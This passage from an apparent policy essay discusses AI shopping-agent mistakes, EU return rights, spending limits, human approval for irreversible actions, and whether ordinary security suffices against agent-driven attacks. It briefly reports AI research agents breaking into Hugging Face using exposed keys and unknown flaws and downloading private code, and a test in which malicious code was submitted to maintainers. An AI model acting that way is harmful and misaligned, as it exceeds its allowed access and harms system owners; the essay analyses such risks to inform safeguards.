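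Most mistakes agents make will be far more ordinary than a break-in. Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to replace her dishwasher and tells it the gap in her kitchen is 45 centimetres wide. The agent buys a 60-centimetre machine for €600.

If the sale is final, the shop owes her nothing, because it delivered what the agent ordered. The agent's provider may say that the shop's page was unclear, or point to terms of service that limit what it has to pay. Her credit-card company may not treat the purchase as unauthorised, since she gave the agent permission to spend. She sells the machine for €350, and her €250 loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

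Now suppose she has 14 days to send it back. She pays €40 to return the machine, gets her €600 back and orders another. Nobody has to establish whether the model, the shop or her own instruction was at fault, which is the question that makes liability for AI difficult. EU law gives consumers this right for most online purchases, with exceptions such as perishable food and hotel bookings for particular dates. American federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

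A reversal window also costs something. Suppose the agent gets one purchase in 100 wrong, and the shop loses €60 on each returned machine. The window then cuts the average cost of mistakes from €2.50 per purchase to €1, counting the shop's loss and the return postage. But easy returns may make developers and users careless. If more than 2.5% of purchases came back, the returns would cost more than mistakes did without the window.

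A spending limit of €700 would have stopped the agent from buying ten dishwashers, but not from buying the wrong one, because the price was what the customer expected. Asking her to approve the measurements would have caught the mistake, but if she had to check every detail, the agent would save her little work.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists ways of undoing an agent's actions among the shared systems needed if agents become widespread. But some actions can't be undone. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, for example, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of the four private code collections that OpenAI's agents had also downloaded. It therefore makes sense to let an agent act freely where others can reverse the result, and to require a person's approval before it publishes something, deletes the only copy of a file or enters a system that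 its user doesn't own. This also limits interruptions, because most steps in an ordinary task are reversible.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

All of these proposals would be less urgent if potential victims could protect themselves with measures they should be taking anyway, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks they largely can. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It found that these were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026).

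The Mythos 5 test partly supports this view. A careful maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI recommends standard security measures as the most effective response. But it warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people being alert.

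The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the NCSC's view. The agents used passwords and access keys left exposed online, which good practice would have prevented. But they also used previously unknown software flaws, so Hugging Face had no update to install. A well-run company can still limit the damage from such flaws by separating its systems and watching for odd behaviour, as Hugging Face's detection of the attack shows. The NCSC was also describing attacks by people with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, while these agents ran on one of OpenAI's most capable research models. If open-weight models catch up within months, the attacks the NCSC sees next year may look more like the one on Hugging Face.

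Relying on ordinary security also puts the burden of defense on every hospital, school and volunteer programmer who might become a target, rather than on the companies that build the agents. Many of these potential targets were behind on basic precautions before agents existed. A small hospital that takes three months to install an update may have escaped attention when attackers needed skilled people and a reason to choose it, but an agent that can try thousands of hospitals overnight could reach it without anyone singling it out.
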